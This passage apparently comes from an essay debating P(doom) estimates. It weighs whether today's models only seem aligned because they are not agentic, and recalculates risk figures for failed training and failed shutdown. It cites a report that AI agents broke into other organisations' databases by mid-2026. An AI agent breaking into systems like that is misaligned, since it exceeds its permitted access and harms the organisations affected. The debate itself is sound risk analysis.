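Bentham's Bulldog relies mainly on the evidence that existing models are friendly. Harms thinks no existing model is aligned, and that they seem aligned because they are too weak to do much harm when they go wrong. When Harms pressed him in private, Bentham's Bulldog conceded that earlier models were not so much nice as "not agentic", meaning that they did not pursue goals of their own. If so, their good behaviour is weak evidence about systems that do. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports that by the summer of 2026 AI agents had broken into other organisations' databases and done other things that the agents admitted were wrong. Such incidents are evidence against the 70 per cent chance he gives ordinary training of working, but they may also make people more willing to shut down a dangerous system.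 If they raised the chance that ordinary training fails from 30 to 50 per cent and lowered the chance that shutdown fails from 40 to 30 per cent, the overall estimate would rise only from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent.
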